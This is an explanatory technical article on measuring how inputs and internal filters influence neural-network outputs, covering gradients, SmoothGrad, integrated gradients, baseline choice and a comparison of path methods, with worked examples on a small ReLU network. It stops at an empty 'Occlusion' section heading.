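# Measuring how inputs and internal filters influence the outputs of deep neural networks

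## Inputs, filters and what it means to influence an output

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It has a series of layers, each of which performs simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The arithmetic depends on weights, often millions of them, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. A person can learn very little from reading the weights about why the network labelled a particular photograph "beagle".

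Researchers have devised methods that give each part of the input, or each internal part of the network, an influence score, which is a number for its effect on the output. For an image, the scores of all the pixels form a picture, usually called a heatmap or saliency map. Papers also use the terms attribution, relevance, importance and contribution, sometimes for the same quantity and sometimes for different ones. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by what receives the score, which can be an input feature, an internal component or a training example. How much each training example shaped the network is a separate question, because it concerns where the weights came from rather than what the trained network does with an input.

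### How a convolutional network computes its output

A convolutional network is a deep network suited to images. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of learned weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The results form a grid called the filter's feature map, or channel, and each number in it is an activation. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the image.

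The layer then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The nonlinearity also makes influence hard to measure. Many networks next shrink the maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

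*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colour planes, so each filter has 147 weights and a bias. After pooling, this layer outputs 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values. Four more convolutional layers follow, whose filters are applied to feature maps instead of pixels. The last of them outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 values in total. These pass into fully connected layers, in which every unit takes every value from the previous layer as input.

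Filters in deeper layers respond to larger and more specific patterns. Zeiler and Fergus looked at the image patches that activated each feature map most strongly. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth.

At the end the network has one raw score per class, the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities. If z(c) is the logit of class c, its probability is

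p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(i)),

where the sum runs over all classes i.

Another necessary tool is the gradient, which is a list of derivatives. The derivative of one number with respect to another is the rate at which the first changes when the second changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Training uses the derivatives of the network's error with respect to its weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass through the layers. With the weights fixed, such a pass can also compute the derivative of a logit with respect to every pixel or every activation. Many influence scores start from gradients because they take little computation.

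Finding the most active filters is not enough to measure influence, because a high activation shows only that a pattern is present, and the output may not depend on that pattern. Zeiler and Fergus give an example using a photograph of a car. The strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the text on the bodywork, but when they slid a grey square over the picture and tracked the probability of the correct class, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

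### Three meanings of influence

"This pixel influenced the output" can mean at least three things: a small change in the pixel would change the output a lot (sensitivity), some share of the output is due to the pixel (contribution), or the output would change if the pixel were removed (effect of removal).

Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same features in opposite orders, even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a formula for capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. An extra dollar in the second investment adds about ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so the output is more sensitive to the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes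 $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000. The investor needs the sensitivities to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to explain the present balance.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity and contribution have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. The paper gives the example of Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2) with both variables at zero. The output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine, so X2 has the whole contribution. But the derivatives are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, because the sine is steepest at zero and the cosine is flat there.

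The effect of removal is the most concrete of the three. One replaces a feature by some stand-in for its absence, runs the network again and subtracts:

effect of removing feature i = target(x) − target(x with feature i replaced).

In the investment formula, this gives the same answer as the contribution, since taking away the first investment lowers the capital by $105,000. Ancona and colleagues therefore group the two as "global" attribution and call sensitivity "local". In a network with ReLUs, the contribution and the effect of removal differ, because the effect of removing one feature depends on which others remain.

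The literature uses "influence" and "attribution" inconsistently. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) uses "influence" only for sensitivity and "attribution" for contribution. Others use either word for anything with a score, so it is safer to look at the formula than the term.

### A small network for comparing methods

A network with two inputs and two internal units is enough to pull the three meanings apart:

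h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

y = 2·h1 − 2·h2

The units h1 and h2 represent filters, and y represents a logit. The input to explain is (3, 2), and the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of a signal, is (0, 0).

At the input, x1 + x2 is 5, so h1 = 5, h2 = 3 and y = 10 − 6 = 4. At the baseline, h1 = 0 and h2 = ReLU(−2) = 0, so y = 0. Between the two, y rises by 2 for every unit of x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 2. After that, h2 grows as fast as h1 and cancels any further increase, so the output saturates at 2·(x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 2) = 4.

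| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2), x1 removed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 0), x2 removed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (3, 2), the input | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

At (3, 2) the output is flat, so its sensitivity to each input is 0. Removing either x1 or x2 alone leaves y at 4. Both measures therefore give each input zero influence, even though removing both inputs lowers y to 0. The example is based on a similar saturating network that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) to show this problem with gradients and one-at-a-time removal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes the same criticism of gradients with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.

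Measuring contribution instead raises a different difficulty, because many sets of scores can account for the same output. Completeness is the requirement that the scores of x1 and x2 add up to 4, the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. Scores of 4 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the number of solutions is infinite, since there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to match. The person designing the method has to add a rule for choosing one solution, because the network does not supply it.

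Each meaning of influence has a drawback. Sensitivity is a fact about the network, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which may be uninformative. The effect of removal is also a fact about the network, but Wang and colleagues note that removal adds noise, and that it is hard to tell how much of a drop in the output is due to that noise. Contribution is what people most often want to know about, but it is the least determined by the network itself.

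### Choosing the target

Before computing any score, one has to choose a target, the single number whose value one wants to explain. The logit of the predicted class is the obvious choice, but there are others, and changing the target can change which filters score highest.

Leino and colleagues show this with a photograph labeled "sports car". They scored the influence of the feature maps in conv4_1, a middle layer of the image classifier VGG16. With the network's output for "sports car" as the target, they traced the two most influential units back to the pixels that most affected each one. These pixels lay on the wheel and the side of the car. They then changed only the target, to the output for "sports car" minus the output for "convertible", and the most influential unit now corresponded to the car's hard top.

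Both answers make sense. A wheel is equally good evidence for a sports car and a convertible, so subtracting cancels it and leaves the part that tells the two apart. The same comparison on several other sports cars also mostly picked out the roof. The evidence is a handful of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. It shows that the target matters, but there is too little of it to show how often the result agrees so well with common sense.

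*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) calls the two kinds of explanation pointwise and contrastive. A pointwise explanation explains why the network chose class A, and a contrastive one explains why it chose A over B. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, tried the contrastive kind on a larger scale. They extracted ten "concepts" per class from a ResNet50, another standard image classifier. Each concept is a recurring direction in the activations of the second-to-last layer. For the pair beagle and English foxhound, which the network often confuses, they scored each concept once for its importance to "beagle" and once for its effect on the margin, the beagle logit minus the foxhound logit.

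The two rankings differed. One concept that ranked high for "beagle" mattered much less to the margin. Another, also from the beagle set, had a strongly negative score, meaning that it pushed the decision towards foxhound. When Visser and colleagues split the scores by class, they found that several concepts raised both logits, as expected of evidence for hounds in general, and these effects partly cancelled. More of the same concepts favoured beagle when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with the beagle less often. The scores therefore depend on which rival class is chosen, as well as on whether one is used.

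Visser and colleagues checked the rankings by deleting concepts in 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two concepts with the highest contrastive scores shifted the margin further in the expected direction than removing two at random. The contrastive ranking's advantage over the ordinary class-by-class ranking was strongest for concepts that favour the rival class. They trust the order and sign of their scores more than the exact sizes, because the ten concepts reproduce the activations only approximately.

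### Logits or probabilities

Even with the class settled, the target can be its logit or its probability, and the two can give different scores for the same image. The reason lies in the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of a probability with respect to a feature x. Rearranged slightly, it is

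∂p(c)/∂x = p(c) · [ ∂z(c)/∂x − Σ p(i) · ∂z(i)/∂x ].

The bracket is the slope of the class's own logit minus the average slope of all the logits, weighted by class probability. If a feature raises every logit at the same rate, the bracket is zero, and the feature has no effect on the probabilities even if the logit's derivative is large.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, even if the amount varies from image to image. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that give identical probabilities around some input but have very different logit gradients, and so very different heatmaps. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this for heatmaps whose values add up to the logits. If any pattern is added equally to the heatmaps of all the classes,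 they still correspond to the same prediction.

Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that, in a picture with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM also highlights the boxer when its target is the tiger cat logit. The heatmap can be correct about the logit, because the dog's region may well raise the tiger cat logit somewhat while raising the boxer logit much more. But it is misleading as an explanation of why the network would answer "tiger cat". When the target is the tiger cat probability instead, the dog's region can drop out of the heatmap.

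Probabilities have their own defect, because they also saturate. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 10, the leading class has a probability of about 0.99995, and a small increase in its logit raises that probability by only about 0.00005 times as much. Gradients of the probability are therefore close to zero where the network is most confident. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a related problem for scores that divide up the output. In their example, the probability depends on x1 + x2 through a sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax, and the baseline is zero, where the probability is 0.5. With x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, x1 gets a score of 0.5. With both at 100, each gets 0.25, so x1's score halves even though its contribution to the sum doubles.

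Researchers disagree on whether probabilities or logits are the better default. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, and logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer logits, but subtract each feature's average score over all classes from its score for a given class. Setpal and Liu subtract the heatmap of one class from that of another. Most of these remedies take the rival classes into account, and the difference between two logits is perhaps the simplest way to do so. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the difference unchanged, and the difference does not saturate as the probability of one class approaches 1. It is also easy to interpret, because z(a) − z(b) equals the logarithm of p(a)/p(b), the log-odds of class a against class b. The drawback is that someone has to choose which rival class to use for the comparison.

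### Which inputs, which units, and compared with what

Measuring influence involves several choices, including the target. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of scoring input features relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) print maps from nine popular methods for one photograph of a bird, and the maps vary widely. Some of that variation arises because the methods measure different things.

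A score can describe one input or a population of inputs, and Leino and colleagues make this choice an explicit setting. A score for a single image helps to explain one decision. A score for all the images of cats describes what the network generally uses to recognize cats, and a score for all the images in the dataset identifies the units that matter across the whole dataset. Positive and negative effects cancel when they are averaged, so a filter that adds 3 to the target in half the images and subtracts 3 in the other half has a mean score of zero. For this reason, Visser and colleagues report both the signed mean and the mean of the absolute values, which would be 3 for this filter.

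The population also limits which units are worth scoring. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may be part of an ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, so its average score means little unless all the images are aligned. A filter responds to roughly the same pattern wherever it occurs, so its average is easier to interpret.

Choosing the unit means choosing a layer and then how finely to divide it. In the input, one can score single pixels, patches or whole objects. Inside the network, one can score a single activation or a complete feature map. Scoring a complete map requires choosing how to combine its values, of which there are 3,025 in a first-layer map of Zeiler and Fergus's network. The measured influence can change from layer to layer. In the small network above, y has zero sensitivity to both inputs at (3, 2), but its derivative is 2 with respect to h1 and −2 with respect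 to h2. The effects of h1 and h2 cancel, so scoring only the inputs would miss them.

The last choice is the baseline, the input that represents the absence of information. It is the hardest to choose well. In a photograph, for example, no pixel value means "no information here". Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: an input of all zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the user ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use black for handwritten digits on a black background. For DNA sequences, they use the expected frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the same sequence.

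The small network shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its output y is 4 higher than at the baseline (0, 0) but the same as at (1, 1), so scores that satisfy completeness must add up to 4 with the first baseline and to zero with the second.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three further options for when only some of the features are absent. One can replace the missing features with fixed values, with values drawn from other inputs and averaged over many draws, or with values drawn only from what is likely given the remaining features. For a dog with one ear missing, these options would fill the gap with a black patch, a series of patches from unrelated photographs, or a series of plausible ears. The last two options agree only if the features are independent of one another, and neighbouring pixels are never independent.

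*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that black or grey areas look empty to people but carry information for a network, depending on its training images, so a good baseline has to suit the particular model. A network that has seen many black cats may treat a black patch as evidence of a cat. Another possible requirement is that the baseline produce a score close to zero for the class, which *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) calls basic missingness. That paper, which deals with medical images, also sets a stricter standard, semantic missingness, under which the baseline must also be a plausible image close to the original. For a scan with a tumour, the natural baseline would be nearly the same scan without the tumour.

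The two works disagree on this last point. *Back to the Baseline* argues that the replacement should be independent of the image, and gives the example of a husky that a network recognizes by the snow behind it. A filler that reconstructs the missing background from the rest of the picture restores the snow, so the cue is never removed. A baseline close to the original is realistic but may keep the evidence it was meant to remove, unless the class score is also checked, as semantic missingness requires. A baseline unrelated to the original removes the evidence but may be unlike anything in the training data, and no choice avoids both risks in every case.

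### From saliency maps to measures for filters

Researchers first measured influence as sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues trace the use of gradients for this purpose to Erhan and colleagues in 2009 and Baehrens and colleagues in 2010. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to image-classifying convolutional networks and produced the first widely used saliency maps. They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values and kept the largest of the three absolute values. Ignoring the sign gives a clean picture but mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it.

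In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus measured the effect of removal by covering parts of the image with a grey square. They also projected the activity of single feature maps back to the pixels to see what had caused it. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues combined this projection with ordinary gradients in guided backpropagation, which gave sharper images. Measures of contribution followed in 2015, when Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the input. Two methods from 2017, DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues and integrated gradients, measure contributions relative to an explicit baseline. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

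Nearly all of this work scored the input. Class activation mapping and its successor, Grad-CAM, also score filters, because they weight each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its importance to a class. They then add the weighted maps into a single heatmap, which does not show the individual filter scores.

In 2018 two groups measured the influence of a network's internal units. Leino and colleagues measured sensitivity by averaging the derivative of the target with respect to a unit over a chosen population of inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan measured contribution using conductance, the part of an integrated-gradients attribution that flows through a given unit. They required scores to add up to the change in the output. Leino and colleagues saw no reason to require this of a sensitivity measure, though they suspected that both kinds of measure would be useful.

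## Scoring inputs with gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest influence score is the gradient itself. Let f(x) be the target for an input x, and let xᵢ be the value of feature i. The score is

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

As Wang and colleagues explain, Simonyan and colleagues arrived at this score through a local approximation. Near the image, the target behaves like a linear function, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b, and the gradients are its weights. A weight is a sensitivity. To get something closer to a contribution, one multiplies it by the value of the feature:

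(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model with no constant term, the products of gradient and input add up to the output. In a ReLU network, the constant b changes from image to image, and the products leave it out. For example, the output of the small network from the previous section is flat around the input (3, 2), so the local linear function is y = 0·x1 + 0·x2 + 4. Gradient and gradient times input both give (0, 0), even though the constant 4 makes up the entire output.

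*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also describes side effects of multiplying the gradients by the input. If zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background always scores zero in the heatmap, however much the network depends on it. A sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap where the gradients have none.

Displaying gradients as an image requires deciding whether to keep their sign and how to handle extreme values. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for ordinary photographs by taking the absolute value of the gradients, possibly because the sign depends on context. The gradients for a ball are negative if it is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also cap values at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise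 leave the rest of the map almost black.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually altered a photograph until it became a slightly different copy that people couldn't distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly.

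Their remedy is to average the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ,

where each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and beyond 50 copies the maps hardly changed. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. That is a judgement by eye, and they concede that the speckle might be a true description of how the network decides, in which case smoothing would hide it.

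The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example to values darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as another source of noise and reports that their share can be as high as 12.6 percent.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation because its noise is usually too small to move the input out of the flat region. In the small network, the gradient is zero until x1 + x2 drops from 5 to below 2. With σ = 0.5, that drop is more than four standard deviations of the sum, so the average gradient is only about 0.00002.

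### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

α measures progress along the line. With a black baseline, the images on the line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to its original brightness. The integral is the average slope of the target with respect to feature i over these copies, and IG multiplies this average by the total change in that feature.

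Completeness follows in a few lines. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) is the target at the baseline and g(1) is the target at the input. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. ReLUs and max pooling make the slope jump at isolated points on the line, but these jumps do not affect the integral.

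In the small network, with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (3α, 2α), so x1 + x2 = 5α. The output's slope with respect to each input is 2 until x1 + x2 reaches 2, at α = 0.4, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 0.4 · 2 = 0.8. This gives x1 a score of 3 · 0.8 = 2.4 and x2 a score of 2 · 0.8 = 1.6. The scores add up to 4, which matches the change in output from the baseline to the input.

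### How many steps the integral needs

We can't solve the integral exactly for a real network, so we compute the gradient at m points on the line and average the gradients. The following results are for the small network, using the midpoint of each of m equal steps.

| Steps | Points with slope 2 | Scores | Sum (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | (3, 2) | 5 |
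| 8 | 3 of 8 | (2.25, 1.5) | 3.75 |
| 10 | 4 of 10 | (2.4, 1.6) | 4 |

Ten steps give the exact answer only because the boundary between two steps happens to fall at α = 0.4, where the slope changes.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) point out that gradient times input is IG with an all-zero baseline and a single step, where the gradient is taken at the input. Taking the gradient at the baseline instead gives the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. In the small network, where the slope just above (0, 0) is 2, that would give (6, 4), which sums to 6 more than the true total.

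Completeness means that exact scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), so comparing the computed sum with this difference checks the numerical integration. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of all the features' slopes together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends this check and reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

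The number of steps also varies in later papers. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which scores routes through a network instead of pixels, tested 8 to 512 steps on 1,012 images and found a gap below 1 percent even at 8 steps. *XU-RS* (2026) computed 73,216 gradients for a language model, using 512 points for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five.

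The error is usually inversely proportional to the number of steps. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for when each gradient is taken at the start of its step. The bound adds up, over all steps, half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length. Doubling the number of equal steps doubles the number of terms but quarters each one, so the total halves. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports roughly this halving in a variant of IG. The bound also suggests placing the points close together where the gradient changes fast and far apart elsewhere to reduce computation.

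Accurate scores require a small gap, but a small gap doesn't guarantee them. If one pixel's score is too high by 1 and another's is too low by 1, the sum is still right. It is safer to double the number of steps and check whether the individual scores, or at least the ranking of the top pixels, stay about the same. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* used a version of this check and found that the top-ranked routes at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 on the vast majority of images. Adding steps can't reveal a badly chosen baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

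### Choosing the baseline

A different baseline can change every score. With a baseline of (1, 1), the line to (3, 2) lies entirely in the small network's flat region, so both IG scores are 0 instead of 2.4 and 1.6.

For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the baseline. It says the baseline should have a class score near zero and carry no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because an image of a microscope, with tiny adversarial changes, could score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. An image of pure noise also meets both conditions, but the paper found that a black baseline can show edges more cleanly.

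Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, however much it affects the network's output. With a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts score zero for the label "killer whale". It also gives a medical example in which zero stands for "missing", so a patient with a blood sugar level of zero gets a score of zero for blood sugar, although that level would be fatal. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

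Sturmfels and colleagues go through several alternatives:

- The image farthest from the input within the valid range avoids matching pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the input and so does not represent absence.
- A blurred copy removes detail in a way people find natural. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring, however, so smooth regions get little credit.
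- Random noise favours no colour, but in any one draw some pixels will happen to match the input.
- Images from the training set represent a missing pixel by the values it might plausibly have had.

When the baselines are noise or training images, one can average the scores over many of them, so that an accidental match in one draw matters less. If the baselines come from the training data, the result is a form of expected gradients. The averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average target over the baselines. In the small network, averaging over (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives (1.2, 0.8), which sums to 4 − 2 = 2. Averaging takes more computation, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients converge more slowly than IG from one baseline.

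Specialised uses may need a more specific baseline. For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes its baselines for tumour slides from slides without tumours. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. The usual baseline replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, with zeros. No word has that embedding, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied IG inside the layers of the language model BERT. The choice of baseline for the attention step, which moves information between words, strongly affected how well scores for parts of a layer agreed with scores for the whole layer. The baseline for the next step had little effect.

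### Why bending the path only moves credit

The line from baseline to input need not be straight. One can integrate the gradients along any smooth route γ(t) from x′ to x, weighting each by how fast the feature is changing at that moment:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt.

The proof of completeness still works because it uses only the network's outputs at the two endpoints. All paths between the same endpoints therefore give scores with the same sum, so if changing the path raises one feature's score, the combined score of the other features falls by the same amount.

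In the small network, suppose x1 rises from 0 to 3 first and x2 then rises from 0 to 2. The output reaches 4 while x1 is still rising, so x1 scores 4 and x2 scores 0. In the reverse order, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 4. The straight-line path, where both inputs rise together, gives x1 2.4 and x2 1.6. Averaging the scores from the two orders gives each input 2, which is its Shapley value.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, explain that the route affects the scores only when features interact. If the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each slope depends only on its own feature and every route gives the same scores. Their example of an interaction is f = x1·x2, with routes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The straight line gives each feature a score of one half. If x1 rises first, the output stays at zero because x2 is still zero,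 so x2 gets the full score of 1 when it rises.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the straight-line path because it preserves symmetry. Two features that play identical roles and have identical values should get identical scores, and a path that changes one before the other can break this. The usual objection is that the straight line passes through unnaturally dim images, where the gradients may be erratic. Kapishnikov (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, introduces the least important features first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, decompose the difference between image and baseline into components and add the largest first, so that broad structure appears before fine texture. They report cleaner maps and better test results, but say that their criterion for choosing the path does not guarantee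 scores that reflect the network.

### Separating the baseline from the path

Other researchers use image generators to keep the intermediate images realistic. They run the generator backwards to turn the photograph into noise, then integrate along the curved path from the noise back to the photograph. This changes both the black baseline and the straight path, so an improvement could come from either change. In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger set out to separate the two effects.

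The evaluation compared 15 methods on nine metrics, using two classifiers (the convolutional ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) and three datasets (1,000 images from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers). Five metrics test whether the scores track the classifier's behaviour. Two of these, deletion and insertion, measure how the class probability changes as the top-scoring pixels are removed or restored. Three other metrics test whether high scores fall on the object, and one tests whether the map changes when the target class does.

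They straightened the curved route for each of two generators, keeping both ends fixed. This gave 48 comparisons per generator, one for each usable combination of dataset, classifier and metric. With a diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With PixelDiT, whose routes are already straighter, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in 25. They then shuffled the generated noise images so that each photograph got a baseline made for another one. Results improved in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened in 7. Finally, they replaced the generated baselines with Gaussian noise clamped to the valid pixel range. The table gives averages over datasets and classifiers.

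| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top pixel on object | Similarity to map for another class (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
| Curved path, diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| Curved path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
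| Straight path, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| Straight paths, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Averaging over 16 noise baselines ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. It uses 16 times as many gradients as a single path, so part of its lead comes from extra computation. But Kavak and Wachinger also tested 16 randomly bent paths from one noise baseline, using the same computation, and the straight paths from 16 baselines won 40 of 48 comparisons and lost one. A single noise baseline, with as many gradients as ordinary IG, beat the black baseline on all nine averages.

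The results are strong evidence that a generator is not worth adding, but weaker evidence that the path never matters. Guided IG starts from the same black image as ordinary IG and differs only in its path, yet it has the better average on seven of the nine metrics. Kavak and Wachinger did not test the spectral method or methods that bend the path inside a generator's compressed representation of images.

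The metrics that alter the image may also be biased towards the noise baselines. They replace pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is probably much closer to the mid-grey at the centre of the Gaussian noise than to black. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their own deletion test on 1,000 images, where the blurred baseline did especially well when they deleted pixels by blurring them. This bias can't fully explain the noise baselines' better results, since they also did better on the metrics that remove no pixels.

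### The case for an all-zero baseline

Cui and Fan defend the all-zero image as a baseline, arguing that the input alone should determine the baseline. They say that requiring a near-zero class score seems reasonable only because IG's original examples were classifiers, whose softmax pushes most scores towards zero. An object detector also outputs box coordinates, and when they gave the detector DETR a black image, it still produced boxes and class scores far from any natural zero. They choose all zeros because people describe a picture by what it contains, implicitly comparing it with a blank black image. They accept that a user may choose another baseline, but the scores then explain the difference between two images. They object to presenting scores from a noise baseline as an explanation of the photograph alone.

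Their point about interpretation is sound, and it also applies to a black baseline, because every IG score explains a difference from the baseline output. Their case for a zero baseline is less convincing, because what zero looks like depends on the encoding. On Kavak and Wachinger's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1, an all-zero image is mid-grey and black is −1.

The two pairs of researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Cui and Fan reject tests that remove pixels, arguing that removal can give one participant all the credit for a joint effect, as if a father alone were responsible for a child because the child would not exist without him. They propose judging a method by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. This error can be used to show that gradient times input is a poor approximation to IG, but it can't be used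 to choose a baseline, because with enough steps IG's error goes to zero for black, grey and noise alike. For ordinary photographs, where dark objects are common, the measured results favour averaging scores across noise baselines. Black is still a sensible baseline where it means that nothing is there, as in images of handwritten digits.

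## Scoring inputs by removing them

Removal methods hide part of the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. Unlike gradient methods, they don't need access to the weights, so they also work on models available only through an API. However, they need many runs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods by how they remove features, which output they track and how they turn the results into scores. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP differ mainly in this last step.

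### Occlusion

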